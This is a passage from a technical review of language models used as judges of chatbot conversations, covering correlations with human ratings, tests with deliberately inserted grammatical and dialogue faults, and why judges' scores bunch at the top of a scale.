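The Lisbon team did worse on whole conversations. In the paraphrase task, its best dialogue-level entry reached 0.3031, against 0.4800 for the baseline. It won the multilingual task with 0.6852, but that is an average over three languages, and the Spanish test set had only three rated conversations. The team and the baseline both scored 0.8080 in Spanish. Without Spanish, the team averages 0.62 and the baseline 0.35.

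### Ten qualities in 2025

Two years later, DSTC12 asked teams for ratings of whole conversations only. Students talked to one of six chatbots for about 15 turns, on topics such as finding an apartment, and then filled in a survey (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). The test set had 120 of these conversations. Teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, because the organisers wanted efficient methods that did not depend on large commercial models.

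The organisers' baseline, Llama-3-8B with one prompt for all ten qualities, beat both teams. Team 1 came from the telecoms company Orange and Aix-Marseille University. Its best-ranked entry, shown in the table, also prompted language models.

| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
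| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average, ignoring minus signs | 0.1681 | 0.1503 | 0.1360 |
| Average, keeping minus signs | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The official ranking ignored the minus signs on correlations, because some participants might have scored a quality in the opposite direction from the survey. But this also rewards a judge for disagreeing with people. With 120 conversations, random scores would average about 0.07 on this measure, so 0.1681 is weaker than it looks. The two teams swap places if the minus signs are counted.

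A correlation over 120 conversations has to exceed about 0.18 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Ten of the thirty correlations in the table do, including all three judges' correlations for overall quality, although the organisers describe most of the thirty as significant.

Some of the failures may come from how the questions were worded. The survey asked students separately whether their partner seemed skilled and whether it seemed talented. The baseline prompt defined both as showing ability in the subject and "providing accurate and relevant information", so the model had almost no basis for telling them apart. On curiosity, the survey asked students how much the chatbot had tried to get to know them, while the prompt asked whether the chatbot explored the topic further.

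All the judges also scored Mistral favourably relative to the other chatbots, but the students ranked it significantly lower. Averaging over many conversations does not remove this kind of error. The organisers think it probably explains why correlations fell so much between the development and test sets, but they don't know why the judges scored Mistral so favourably.

So the Charles University team's conclusion that judges can at least compare systems does not always hold. It did hold in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants that work through dialogue. People rated 360 dialogues from 12 systems on a three-point scale. The judge's agreement with them, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. Yet among pairs of systems that people rated significantly differently, the judge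 ranked 100% correctly for naturalness and 84.3% for coherence. Such pairs are easier to rank than the ones left out.

Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) give Team 1's account of the data in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*. Only one person rated each conversation, and only 54 of the 185 development conversations had ratings for all ten qualities. The scales also changed between the development and test data, from 1–12 to 1–10 for empathy and from 0–100 to 1–10 for relevance.

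The team had also trained regression models. Their correlations for relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 on held-out development data, but from −0.10 to 0.14 on the test set. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting. Mixed scales may have contributed, since most development ratings for these qualities were between 6 and 10 on a scale that supposedly went up to 100. If one batch of conversations was rated out of 10 and another out of 100, a model could achieve high correlations just by distinguishing the batches.

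Prompted models were no more consistent. For each quality, the team chose the prompt, model and conversation excerpt that worked best on the development data. Outside that data, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.38 to 0.01 for trust and from 0.33 to −0.22 for skill, but rose from −0.02 to 0.37 for curiosity.

### Studies that report close agreement

Other studies report much higher correlations. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that hold spoken conversations in Chinese. GPT-4o read the text of each response and rated it from 0 to 5, and three people rated the same responses independently. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating was 0.83 for empathy (100 responses), 0.78 for natural small talk (100 responses) and 0.77 for replying in the user's dialect (500 responses).

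Li and colleagues also conclude that judges slightly compress the scale, because the regression lines between judge and human scores mostly have slopes below 1, but imperfect correlation alone can produce such slopes. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two standard deviations, which for GPT-4o lies between 0.89 and 1.15. GPT-4o's scores therefore varied about as much as people's did and showed no sign of being nearly constant.

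*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) concludes that human and model judgments "align closely", but on weaker evidence. The study used 20 conversations in which a speaker has a short personal profile, with three responses to each: the original human one and one from each of two chatbots. Two people, one of them an author, and two language models rated all the responses. The human responses received the highest average ratings from both the people (3.85 out of 5) and the models (4.08). Both groups rated the same chatbot lowest, but the difference between the two chatbots was too small to be significant.

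Agreement was much weaker within a single source. Correlations between a person's ratings and a model's averaged 0.29 to 0.54, and the two people's ratings correlated at 0.44. Zhang and Traum found no significant differences between the human–model correlations, but a test on 20 items would miss all but very large differences. With that many items, a correlation of 0.45 has a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.74. The study supports little beyond the claim that these models recognise a human response among chatbot responses.

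### Why the results differ so much

Differences in model strength surely explain some of the variation in correlation among weak models, since the open models of 2023 often failed to produce a number at all, but they explain less among capable models. GPT-4o's correlation with the average of three raters was 0.77 to 0.83 on Chinese spoken dialogue, but only 0.34 to 0.65 in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style after extensive work on the prompt. In the Chinese study, Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open model, did nearly as well as GPT-4o and slightly better on small talk.

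The correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings depends heavily on how varied the responses are. The Chinese study pooled responses from five chatbots of very different quality. On a scale of 0 to 100, people gave the best one 59 for empathy and the worst one 8. If differences between chatbots accounted for half of the variance in human ratings, a judge could reach a pooled correlation of 0.71 by giving every response from a chatbot that chatbot's average human rating. The pooled figure would not show that the judge's scores were constant within each chatbot. GPT-4o may not have behaved this way, but only correlations within each chatbot could rule it out.

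*ES-MemEval* (2026), on chatbots for long-term emotional support, shows how the spread of ratings affects correlation when the judging procedure stays the same. The Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings was 0.61 for one version of a chatbot and 0.20 for another. Yet the judge matched the human rating exactly in 70% of cases for the first version and 86.7% for the second. The second version's responses were good enough that most human ratings were at the top of the scale, so a few disagreements determined the correlation.

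Averaging over raters helps too, but by a predictable amount. If two raters correlate at ρ on average, the average of k raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

In the Chinese study, pairs of raters correlated at 0.75 for empathy, so the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.90. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.83 with that average would have been about 0.76 with a single rater. Using only one rater per conversation must also have lowered the DSTC12 correlations. If two students' ratings had correlated at 0.4, even a perfect judge could have reached only 0.63, though that is still far above the observed 0.17.

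Model judges can disagree with human raters even when the raters agree with each other. Human ratings of Chinese dialect use correlated at 0.93 with each other, but GPT-4o reached only 0.77. *StoryMI* (2026), which studied artificial therapy conversations, found a wider gap. Raters agreed well on whether the therapist followed the prescribed technique, with a kappa of 0.79, but the judges' correlations with them were below 0.10. Correlations were no better for coherence, naturalness and empathy, but reached 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress. The study suggests that judges can detect whether a conversation moves forward without repeating itself, but struggle with subtler qualities. That fits the DSTC12 results, where the baseline did best on non-repetition, although model judging of empathy did well in the Chinese study.

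Small samples make all these comparisons less certain. *SocialPersona* (2026) checked GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max against three raters on 30 responses and treats the significant correlations as validation of both judges. With 30 responses, a correlation becomes significant at the 1% level from about 0.46, where the confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.71. Significance is therefore evidence of some relation between a judge's scores and the raters' scores, but the true correlation could be almost useless or quite good.

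### What a correlation leaves open

A judge's ranking of a set of responses can correlate highly with the human ranking even if the judge did not rate the quality it was asked about. The Lisbon team's weights reflect how well each score predicted human ratings on the development data. For grammatical correctness, ChatGPT's grammar rating got a weight of 0.258, its relevance rating 0.242 and its appropriateness rating 0.238, while the model trained to detect shuffled and missing words got 0.021. A judge could apparently predict human grammar ratings almost as well by rating relevance. Good responses tend to be good in several ways, and people may let one quality influence their rating of another.

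Judging a model by its correlation with human ratings also assumes that those ratings are correct. Mendonça and colleagues looked at responses where ChatGPT and people differed by more than three points, and in every case ChatGPT had given the lower score. One chatbot said that oversized tennis rackets were "manufactured by weed". People gave the response 5.0 for relevance and 4.3 for grammar, while ChatGPT gave it 1 and 2. The team suspects that ChatGPT's training led it to mark the response down for the word "weed". In another case, people gave full marks for grammar to a nearly incomprehensible reply, and ChatGPT gave it a 1. The team concedes that some of the human scores there may have been too high, but the disagreement still lowers ChatGPT's correlation with the human ratings.

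Agreement between two judges cannot replace comparison with human ratings. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as its judge for training because its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude Opus 4.5's on two qualities. But if one judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with a second judge's, and the second's correlate at 0.35 with human ratings, the first judge's correlation with human ratings could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.99.

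Correlation with human ratings can't be calculated when a judge gives every dialogue the same score. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of empathetic medical conversations in Japanese, had this problem when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave every dialogue in some sets a perfect 5. For those sets, the study rightly reported the constant score and the average difference from human ratings. Crowd workers rated the same 100 dialogues per model and did not give the GPT model perfect marks on all seven qualities. For most other models, the judge's ratings correlated moderately or strongly with the crowd workers' ratings. The judge may have missed real flaws in the GPT model's dialogues, or the crowd workers may have marked down dialogues that had none. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing where the flaws are.

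## Tests on responses with known errors

A researcher can test a judge by introducing an error into a copy of a good response and having the judge rate both versions. If the score falls, the judge can detect that kind of error, and constant scores on other responses suggest that few of them contain it. If the score stays the same, the judge either misses the error or does not count it, so its constant scores are not evidence that the responses are sound.

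A judge might also lower its score after any edit, so a good test includes harmless edits. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built 2,400 edited answers for *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, and 516 of them are paraphrases or other changes that should not affect the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also combines edits that should reverse a verdict with changes of format or wording that should not.

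### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

Grammar is the easiest quality to test this way, because linguists have large stocks of sentences with known faults. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used 80 sentences, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each of eight constructions. One of the ungrammatical sentences is long and lacks the verb for what an athlete did with a stolen trophy. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence.

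Accuracy was 56% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%, and 74.7% of all answers were "yes". The reported accuracies and shares of "yes" answers imply the other figures in this table:

| Model | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences | Accuracy | Correlation with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 69% | 51% | 59.0% | 0.18 |
| text-davinci-003 | 95% | 84% | 55.6% | 0.18 |
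| ChatGPT | 82% | 68% | 57.0% | 0.16 |

So text-davinci-003 gave near-constant answers, although half the sentences were ungrammatical. A test using only grammatical sentences would have made it look excellent. Taking the most frequent answer for each sentence worsened the bias, raising the share of "yes" answers to 85%. The 80 native speakers who judged the same sentences were far more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical ones.

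Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the question also tests whether a model can interpret the phrase "grammatically correct". They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence nearly every time, except in sentences with several nested clauses, on which people also scored below chance (47.1%).

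They also disputed some of the labels. For example, 43% of the human participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had counted as wrong.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question but told the models to answer C for correct or N for not correct, as the human participants had been told. The bias towards "yes" disappeared for every model except text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-003 still performed near chance, so its answers had become more varied but not more accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

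Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that a sentence is either grammatical or not, and that nobody should need a second sentence to judge it. The best probability threshold they found for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 58% to 60% correctly, about the same as the original answers. They also criticised the coding of the new answers, which had accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct response.

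The overlap in probabilities has a simple explanation. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence s as

$$P(s)=\sum_{m,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

where m is the message and g records whether the speaker expresses it grammatically. An unusual message makes a correct sentence improbable. GPT-2, for instance, finds "The moons emerge" less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Comparing two versions of one message largely removes this influence. The models in that study chose correctly in about 80% of matched pairs, but separated unmatched sentences poorly.

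In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal states, much as the Charles University team did with embeddings. The classifier worked better than the models' probabilities for detecting ungrammatical sentences, although its training examples were ordinary sentences with words randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled.

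Hu and colleagues therefore have the better argument about models' ability to distinguish good grammar from bad. But a judge normally rates one response at a time with a number, which is much closer to what Dentella and colleagues tested. A model with that ability can still give a 5 to both grammatical and ungrammatical responses.

Asking a model to reason before judging may not help either. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) found that models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often begin a grammaticality judgment by paraphrasing the sentence. The paraphrase tends to correct the error, and the model then judges the sentence grammatical.

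Newer models did better than those in the original dispute. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) report a repeat of the test with four of the constructions. ChatGPT-4, tested in September 2023, was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Dentella and colleagues say it no longer showed the bias towards "yes". But its accuracy on grammatical sentences was 93.5%, which implies only about 67% on ungrammatical ones, so it still accepted about a third of the ungrammatical sentences while rejecting few of the grammatical ones.

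Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, came closer to a judge's task by asking GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5. Grammatical sentences typically got a 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones a 1 or 2, which is good evidence that a five-point grammar scale need not produce constant scores. However, for questions like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", GPT-4 matched the expected ratings for 83% of the English items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones.

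### Small errors in long answers

Grammar stands out less in a chatbot's answer than in a sentence presented alone, because the judge has much else to consider. Doddapaneni and colleagues inserted 22 kinds of errors into long answers by GPT-4 Turbo, including wrong facts, faulty calculations, misspellings, and agreement errors such as "This are good". Human annotators checked the edits. On average, five widely used judge models missed more than half of the drops in quality, and they had trouble even with spelling and grammar errors.

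In some cases the judge's explanation identified the error, but its score was no lower. When this happens, the constant scores come from how the judge converts its assessment into a number, rather than from a failure to detect the error. Reading a few explanations is a quick way to check for this.

### Faults inserted into conversations

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, compared 30 models on 12 dialogue datasets, six of single responses and six of whole conversations. People had rated only part of the data, and GPT-4 supplied the missing ratings, including all ratings for five of the six conversation datasets. GPT-4's Pearson correlations with the human ratings alone averaged 0.56 for responses and 0.67 for conversations, while ChatGPT's averaged 0.48 and 0.63.

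They then inserted 14 kinds of fault and tested seven of the stronger judges, not including GPT-4. A judge counted as detecting a fault if its score for the affected quality fell by more than a threshold of 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the fault. The table gives detection rates for three of the judges.

| Inserted fault | Quality rated | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply taken from elsewhere | relevance | 62% | 39% | 43% |
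| Contradicts the conversation | relevance | 53% | 10% | 53% |
| Part of the reply repeated | understandability | 13% | 14% | 2% |
| Unnatural paraphrase | understandability | 31% | 45% | 7% |
| Dull reply | interestingness | 43% | 11% | 25% |
| Turns in shuffled order | coherence | 44% | 54% | 16% |
| Turns replaced | coherence | 49% | 73% | 8% |
| Speaker contradicts themselves | engagingness | 37% | 8% | 54% |
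| Turns duplicated | engagingness | 23% | 10% | 67% |
| Content removed | informativeness | 36% | 4% | 23% |

Every judge except PaLM 2 missed more than half of the replies taken from elsewhere, even though these are about as bad as replies can be. No judge detected more than 14% of the repetitions within a reply. Repetition makes a response longer, and some judges may rate longer responses higher. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses repeated sentences to test for this preference.

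ChatGPT had the highest average correlation of the 30 models at both levels but detected only 22% of the faults on average. Llama 2 Chat 13B had a lower correlation on whole conversations (0.52 against 0.64) but detected 39% of the faults in them. A judge can apparently track large differences between ordinary conversations and still miss most specific faults.

Some of these misses may be correct judgments. A reply that contradicts the conversation can still be on topic, so a judge is arguably right to leave its relevance score unchanged. The thresholds also hide small drops. For the open models, Zhang and colleagues used as the score the probability of answering "Yes" to a question such as whether the response is relevant. Baize, one of these models, detected none of the dull replies, but its probabilities could have fallen by 0.15 each time without counting as a detection.

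In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) avoided thresholds by checking only whether the original response scored higher than a damaged one. They used 160 conversations from the DailyDialog and Topical-Chat datasets, with up to 20 damaged responses for each. Some had jumbled or missing words, some were stock phrases, and others repeated an earlier turn or began with a label such as "user:".

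On DailyDialog, judges that printed a single score did not score the original higher in 5% to 11% of the pairs with ungrammatical responses. On Topical-Chat, where responses are longer, the figure was at most 3%. Most of the ungrammatical responses were severely damaged, for example by reversing the order of all the words. When only the punctuation was missing, the judges gave both versions the same score in 21% to 39% of cases. A missing full stop hardly counts as an error in a chat, so the judges may have detected it without lowering the score.

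The GPT-4o judge's single scores had the highest overall correlation with human ratings on DailyDialog, but the judge did not score the original higher in 27% of the pairs with speaker labels, also because of ties. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, lowered this to 3% but slightly reduced the correlation.

### Tests of newer judges

Most of the models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and their detection rates may not hold for current models. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 leading models of early 2026 on pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one turn, such as an invented answer or a forgotten instruction. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

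The judges' ratings spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points, so on the usual Elo scale the best judge's odds of getting a given pair right were nearly 1,000 times the worst judge's. The weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw whatever the actual flaw was, which is another form of constant score. Rewriting the prompt for a middling judge did not make it as good as the best judges at the same price.

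Tang and colleagues generated the two conversations in a pair separately. A judge given both a conversation and a damaged copy of it could find the error by comparing them. Damaged copies are still a fair test for a judge that rates each response in a separate call, because it can't compare the two.

Small models still do badly on these tests. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote pairs of responses, one to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each response separately. Across 493 pairs, Qwen gave the better verdict to the response written to satisfy the criterion 37.7% of the time, to the one written to violate it 17.8% of the time, and the same verdict to both 44.4% of the time.

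None of these 2026 tests has a judge rate grammar on a five-point scale, so a developer who depends on such ratings has to test her own judge. This takes about an hour.

### A test with 20 responses

She picks 20 of her chatbot's responses and checks by hand that they have no errors. In a copy of each, she changes one verb so that it no longer agrees with its subject. For example, "My sister works nights" becomes "My sister work nights". The judge rates all 40 responses, each in a separate call, with the same prompt and conversation history as in normal use. For each pair, she subtracts the damaged copy's score from the clean one's.

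These are four results she might get:

| Clean responses | Damaged copies | Lower / same / higher after damage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 5 | all 5 | 0 / 20 / 0 | The judge misses agreement errors or ignores them |
| all 5 | fourteen 4s, six 5s | 14 / 6 / 0 | The judge detects most agreement errors |
| 4s and 5s | 4s and 5s | 9 / 9 / 2 | Weak detection, or only noise |
| all 3 | all 3 | 0 / 20 / 0 | The script may be entering a 3 for unreadable output |

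A sign test helps interpret the third result. It ignores the unchanged pairs and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. For 9 drops and 2 rises the probability is 6.5%, so noise remains possible. For 6 drops and no rises it would be 3%. She should also make 20 harmless edits, such as changing "film" to "movie", because drops after those would show that the judge reacts to something other than grammar.

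A useful next test is a more severe error, such as reversing the word order. If the score falls, the judge does respond to grammar, but a single minor error is not enough to lower its score from 5.

The test also helps interpret the thousand 5s that the developer started with. Suppose a share e of her chatbots' responses contain an agreement error and the judge detects a share d of them. The chance that all 1,000 responses get a 5 is then

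$$(1-ed)^{1000}$$

which drops below 5% once ed exceeds about 0.003. In the second result d is 14 out of 20, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. Even at 46%, e is unlikely to be above 0.65%, or six or seven responses in a thousand. The constant score is then good news about her chatbots' verb agreement. With the first result d could be zero, and the thousand 5s put no limit on the number of errors.

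### Inserted errors and real ones

This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to detect as inserted ones. Wang and colleagues note that natural ungrammatical sentences are rarely ordinary sentences with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. Some of these changes also leave a sentence grammatical. When they had a language model check 5,000 of their altered sentences, it classified about 6% as grammatical. Modern chatbots seldom make errors like "My sister work nights", so a judge might pass the test and still miss the awkward or ambiguous sentences that chatbots do write.

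Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. A judge that overlooks a plain agreement error is unlikely to notice subtler ones.

More realistic faults take more work to construct. *SAGE* (2026), which covers assistants that complete tasks such as bookings, inserts replies like "Booking confirmed." while the assistant's record still lacks a required detail. The wording shows no error, so only a judge that can see the record could know that the reply is false.

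The developer can also test the judge on grammar by removing errors. She collects responses that people have marked down for grammar, has an editor correct only the grammar, and checks whether the judge's score rises. This tests the judge on errors her chatbots really make, but if they make very few, she might have to read thousands of responses to find 20.

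## Where ratings bunch together, and why

Researchers can test what a judge detects by inserting errors into conversations, but they need its scores for ordinary conversations to see how often its ratings bunch together in practice. Two studies from 2025 report a constant score in enough detail to examine its possible causes.

### A constant score for toxicity

In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers*, Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025) used open language models to write conversations in 29 languages. They had GPT-4o rate a sample for several qualities, including toxicity on a scale from 1 (extremely toxic) to 5 (harmless). Thirty volunteers rated some of the same conversations in Arabic, Chinese, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. GPT-4o gave every one of those conversations a 5 for toxicity, so its correlation with the volunteers was undefined (NaN). The same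 happened with the short texts that set the scene for each conversation.

The volunteers' ratings averaged 4.70 for the conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.74, and 4.80 for the scene-setting texts, with a standard deviation of 0.59. Njifenjou and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4o agreed that the material was mostly harmless, which is true on average. But for whole-number ratings to have the mean and standard deviation reported for the conversations, between 14% and 22% of them must be below 5, and GPT-4o's scores do not reflect those lower ratings.

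Some of the lower ratings may be mistakes. A volunteer could easily assume that a higher toxicity score means more toxicity, and give a harmless conversation a 1. The volunteers also agreed poorly with each other. Cohen's kappa across all the rated qualities was between 0.05 and 0.28, depending on the language.

GPT-4o does sometimes give lower toxicity scores. Its averages on an older set of conversations and speaker profiles were between 4.86 and 4.98, so it must have marked down a few of them. Its scores for the other qualities of the new conversations also varied, and correlated with the volunteers' ratings at 0.21 to 0.44, so whatever made the toxicity scores constant did not affect all of its scores.

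### A role-play study in which one quality never varied

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, worked with a company that sells communication training. In one of its exercises, the user negotiates a software contract with a virtual supplier, whose lines a person wrote in advance. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model generated an alternative line for each of 23 turns, giving 46 responses in all.

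Thirty-eight people took part, and 19 of them rated each response. They gave separate scores of 0 or 1 for whether it was understandable in context and whether it used the background knowledge, 1 to 3 for how natural it was, how interesting it was and how well it maintained the context, and 1 to 5 for its overall quality. Most participants preferred the human-written line in 20 of the 23 turns. As the conversation went on, ratings of the model's lines fell relative to ratings of the human-written ones.

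Lu and colleagues then compared four judges' scores with these ratings. For the best judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, they also tried four ways of adding rated examples to the prompt. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

| Judge and examples | Understandable, all responses | Overall quality, all responses | Overall quality, model-written | Overall quality, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
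| Mistral 7B, none | 0.098 | 0.308 | 0.333 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | −0.053 | 0.232 | 0.168 | 0.175 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B, none | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.230 |
| Gemini, none | undefined | 0.519 | −0.001 | 0.632 |
| Gemini, first three turns | undefined | 0.555 | 0.144 | 0.538 |
| Gemini, three random turns | undefined | 0.549 | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| Gemini, first six turns | undefined | 0.629 | 0.358 | 0.466 |
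| Gemini, six random turns | undefined | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.516 |

Without examples, Gemini's ratings of overall quality did not correlate with people's ratings of the model-written lines. Six examples chosen at random from the whole conversation raised the correlation to 0.659, while six from the start raised it only to 0.358. The random examples may have shown Gemini a wider range of quality, since the model's lines got worse later in the conversation.

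The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 23 responses, a correlation of 0.659 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.84, and it is the best of four attempts. If the examples were also among the responses used for the correlation, the judge could have copied their ratings from the prompt. For use of background knowledge, the correlation over all responses fell from 0.478 to 0.211 when the examples were added.

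Lu and colleagues then used the prompt with six random examples on three other training exercises, for which they had no human ratings. The judge's scores for the model's lines again declined relative to those for the human-written lines, but the difference in trend was not quite significant (p = 0.067).

Gemini rated every response as understandable under all five prompts. Human ratings hardly varied either, and Lu and colleagues attribute the constant score to a ceiling effect. The two-point scale makes this effect stronger. If 18 of 19 people call a response understandable, its human rating is 0.95, but a judge that agrees with the majority can only answer 1. A judge could agree with the majority on all 46 responses and still have an undefined correlation with the human ratings, because its own scores would not vary.

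The examples could hardly have changed this, since nearly all of them must have had the top rating for this quality. The constant judge was probably better here than the smaller judges, which varied their answers but had correlations close to zero over all responses and from −0.16 to −0.41 on the human-written lines.

But the study can't show whether Gemini would have noticed a response that made no sense. The closest case may be a model-written line that offers "a 14% discount" in a negotiation about a price increase. The line is clear on its own, but it is debatable whether it is understandable in context.

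### Qualities on which chatbots no longer differ

Constant scores of this kind should become more common as chatbots improve. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, argue that researchers test judges on outdated material. Most of the usual datasets contain responses from chatbots that predate large language models, and these older chatbots often wrote broken or irrelevant sentences. The datasets therefore focus on fluency and relevance, on which current chatbots hardly differ.

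In one example, GPT-4 rated three replies to the same remark. Mitsuku, an older chatbot, replied "Is there only one?", which makes little sense in context. GPT-4 gave that reply a 2 for relevance and gave the replies from Claude 3 and Llama 3 a 5 each. It gave all three a 5 for fluency, so even here the fluency score did not distinguish between them.

Mendonça and colleagues also had three members of their lab check 100 short dialogues written by GPT-3.5. None of them found a fluency problem, so the agreement between annotators was undefined too. The eight judges the researchers tried, which combined several models and prompts, were right about fluency 97% to 100% of the time. Their correlations with the annotators were only 0.12 to 0.27 for coherence and 0.02 to 0.43 for common sense. The researchers want future benchmarks to concentrate on those two qualities.

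Their advice is good, but they also conclude that dialogues lacking fluency are "both easy to detect, and hard to find", and the experiment only shows that they are hard to find. A judge that calls everything fluent would have scored 100%, because there were no errors to miss. When Doddapaneni and colleagues inserted spelling and grammar errors into long answers, their judges had trouble finding them. Finding no faulty dialogue among 100 is also consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%, which could matter to a company with millions of conversations.

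The argument also applies mainly to English and other languages with plenty of training text. When Njifenjou and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write in Yoruba, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.67 across all qualities, compared with 4.56 for its English.

### Bunching in other kinds of text

Judges' scores also bunch together on material other than conversations, and some of that material is certainly not uniformly good.

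The clearest case comes from mathematics. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected ten solutions to each of 70 research-level problems. For each problem, experts wrote one solution and language models wrote nine, five of which were wrong. Four judges rated every solution from 1 to 10, using a prompt that defined each level of the scale. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, but the two Qwen3 judges gave scores bunched near 10, although half the solutions were wrong and the prompt reserved a 10 for complete and rigorous ones.

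Surprisingly, this bunching reduced the Qwen3 judges' accuracy only slightly. Given one correct and one wrong solution, the larger Qwen3 judge ranked them correctly 69% of the time and the larger GPT-OSS judge 71%, with ties counted as half. Son and colleagues averaged 64 ratings per solution, which can separate two solutions even if almost every rating is a 10. A developer who collects one rating per response would not have this advantage.

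*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compares the scores 12 judges gave to pairs of general chatbot responses, one preferred and one rejected. On a ten-point scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but some judges' averages for the rejected ones were between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, the judges gave both responses the same score in 43% to 69% of pairs.

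A wider scale allows more distinct scores, but judges may use only some of them. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated news summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the 64,000 scores were between 70 and 100, and 90 and 95 were the most common. Scores below 60 were very rare, as were scores between the round numbers, such as 92.

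LLM judges' essay scores can bunch together in the middle of the scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian university entrance exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points higher than people had, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower.

Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. An essay often lands in the bottom fifth partly because its human score happened to be too low, so almost any second score will be higher. To remove the artefact, Sunkavalli repeated the analysis on four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored independently, sorting the essays by one person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other's. The effect then depended on the material. The judges still compressed the scale on two sets, showed no effect on the third,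 and exaggerated the differences between essays on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

### Uniformly good material

If every response deserves a 5, an accurate judge gives every response a 5. This probably explains most of the role-play result and the fluency result, because people also found little to mark down. *Reference-Free Rating* similarly suggests that its own scores bunched together because most responses look strong when a judge sees them one at a time. The study did not test this explanation directly, and the explanation does not fit the mathematics results, where half the solutions were wrong.

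A judge's bunched scores suggest that the responses are good if people's ratings of the same responses also bunch together and the judge lowers its score when someone damages a response.

### Leniency from training

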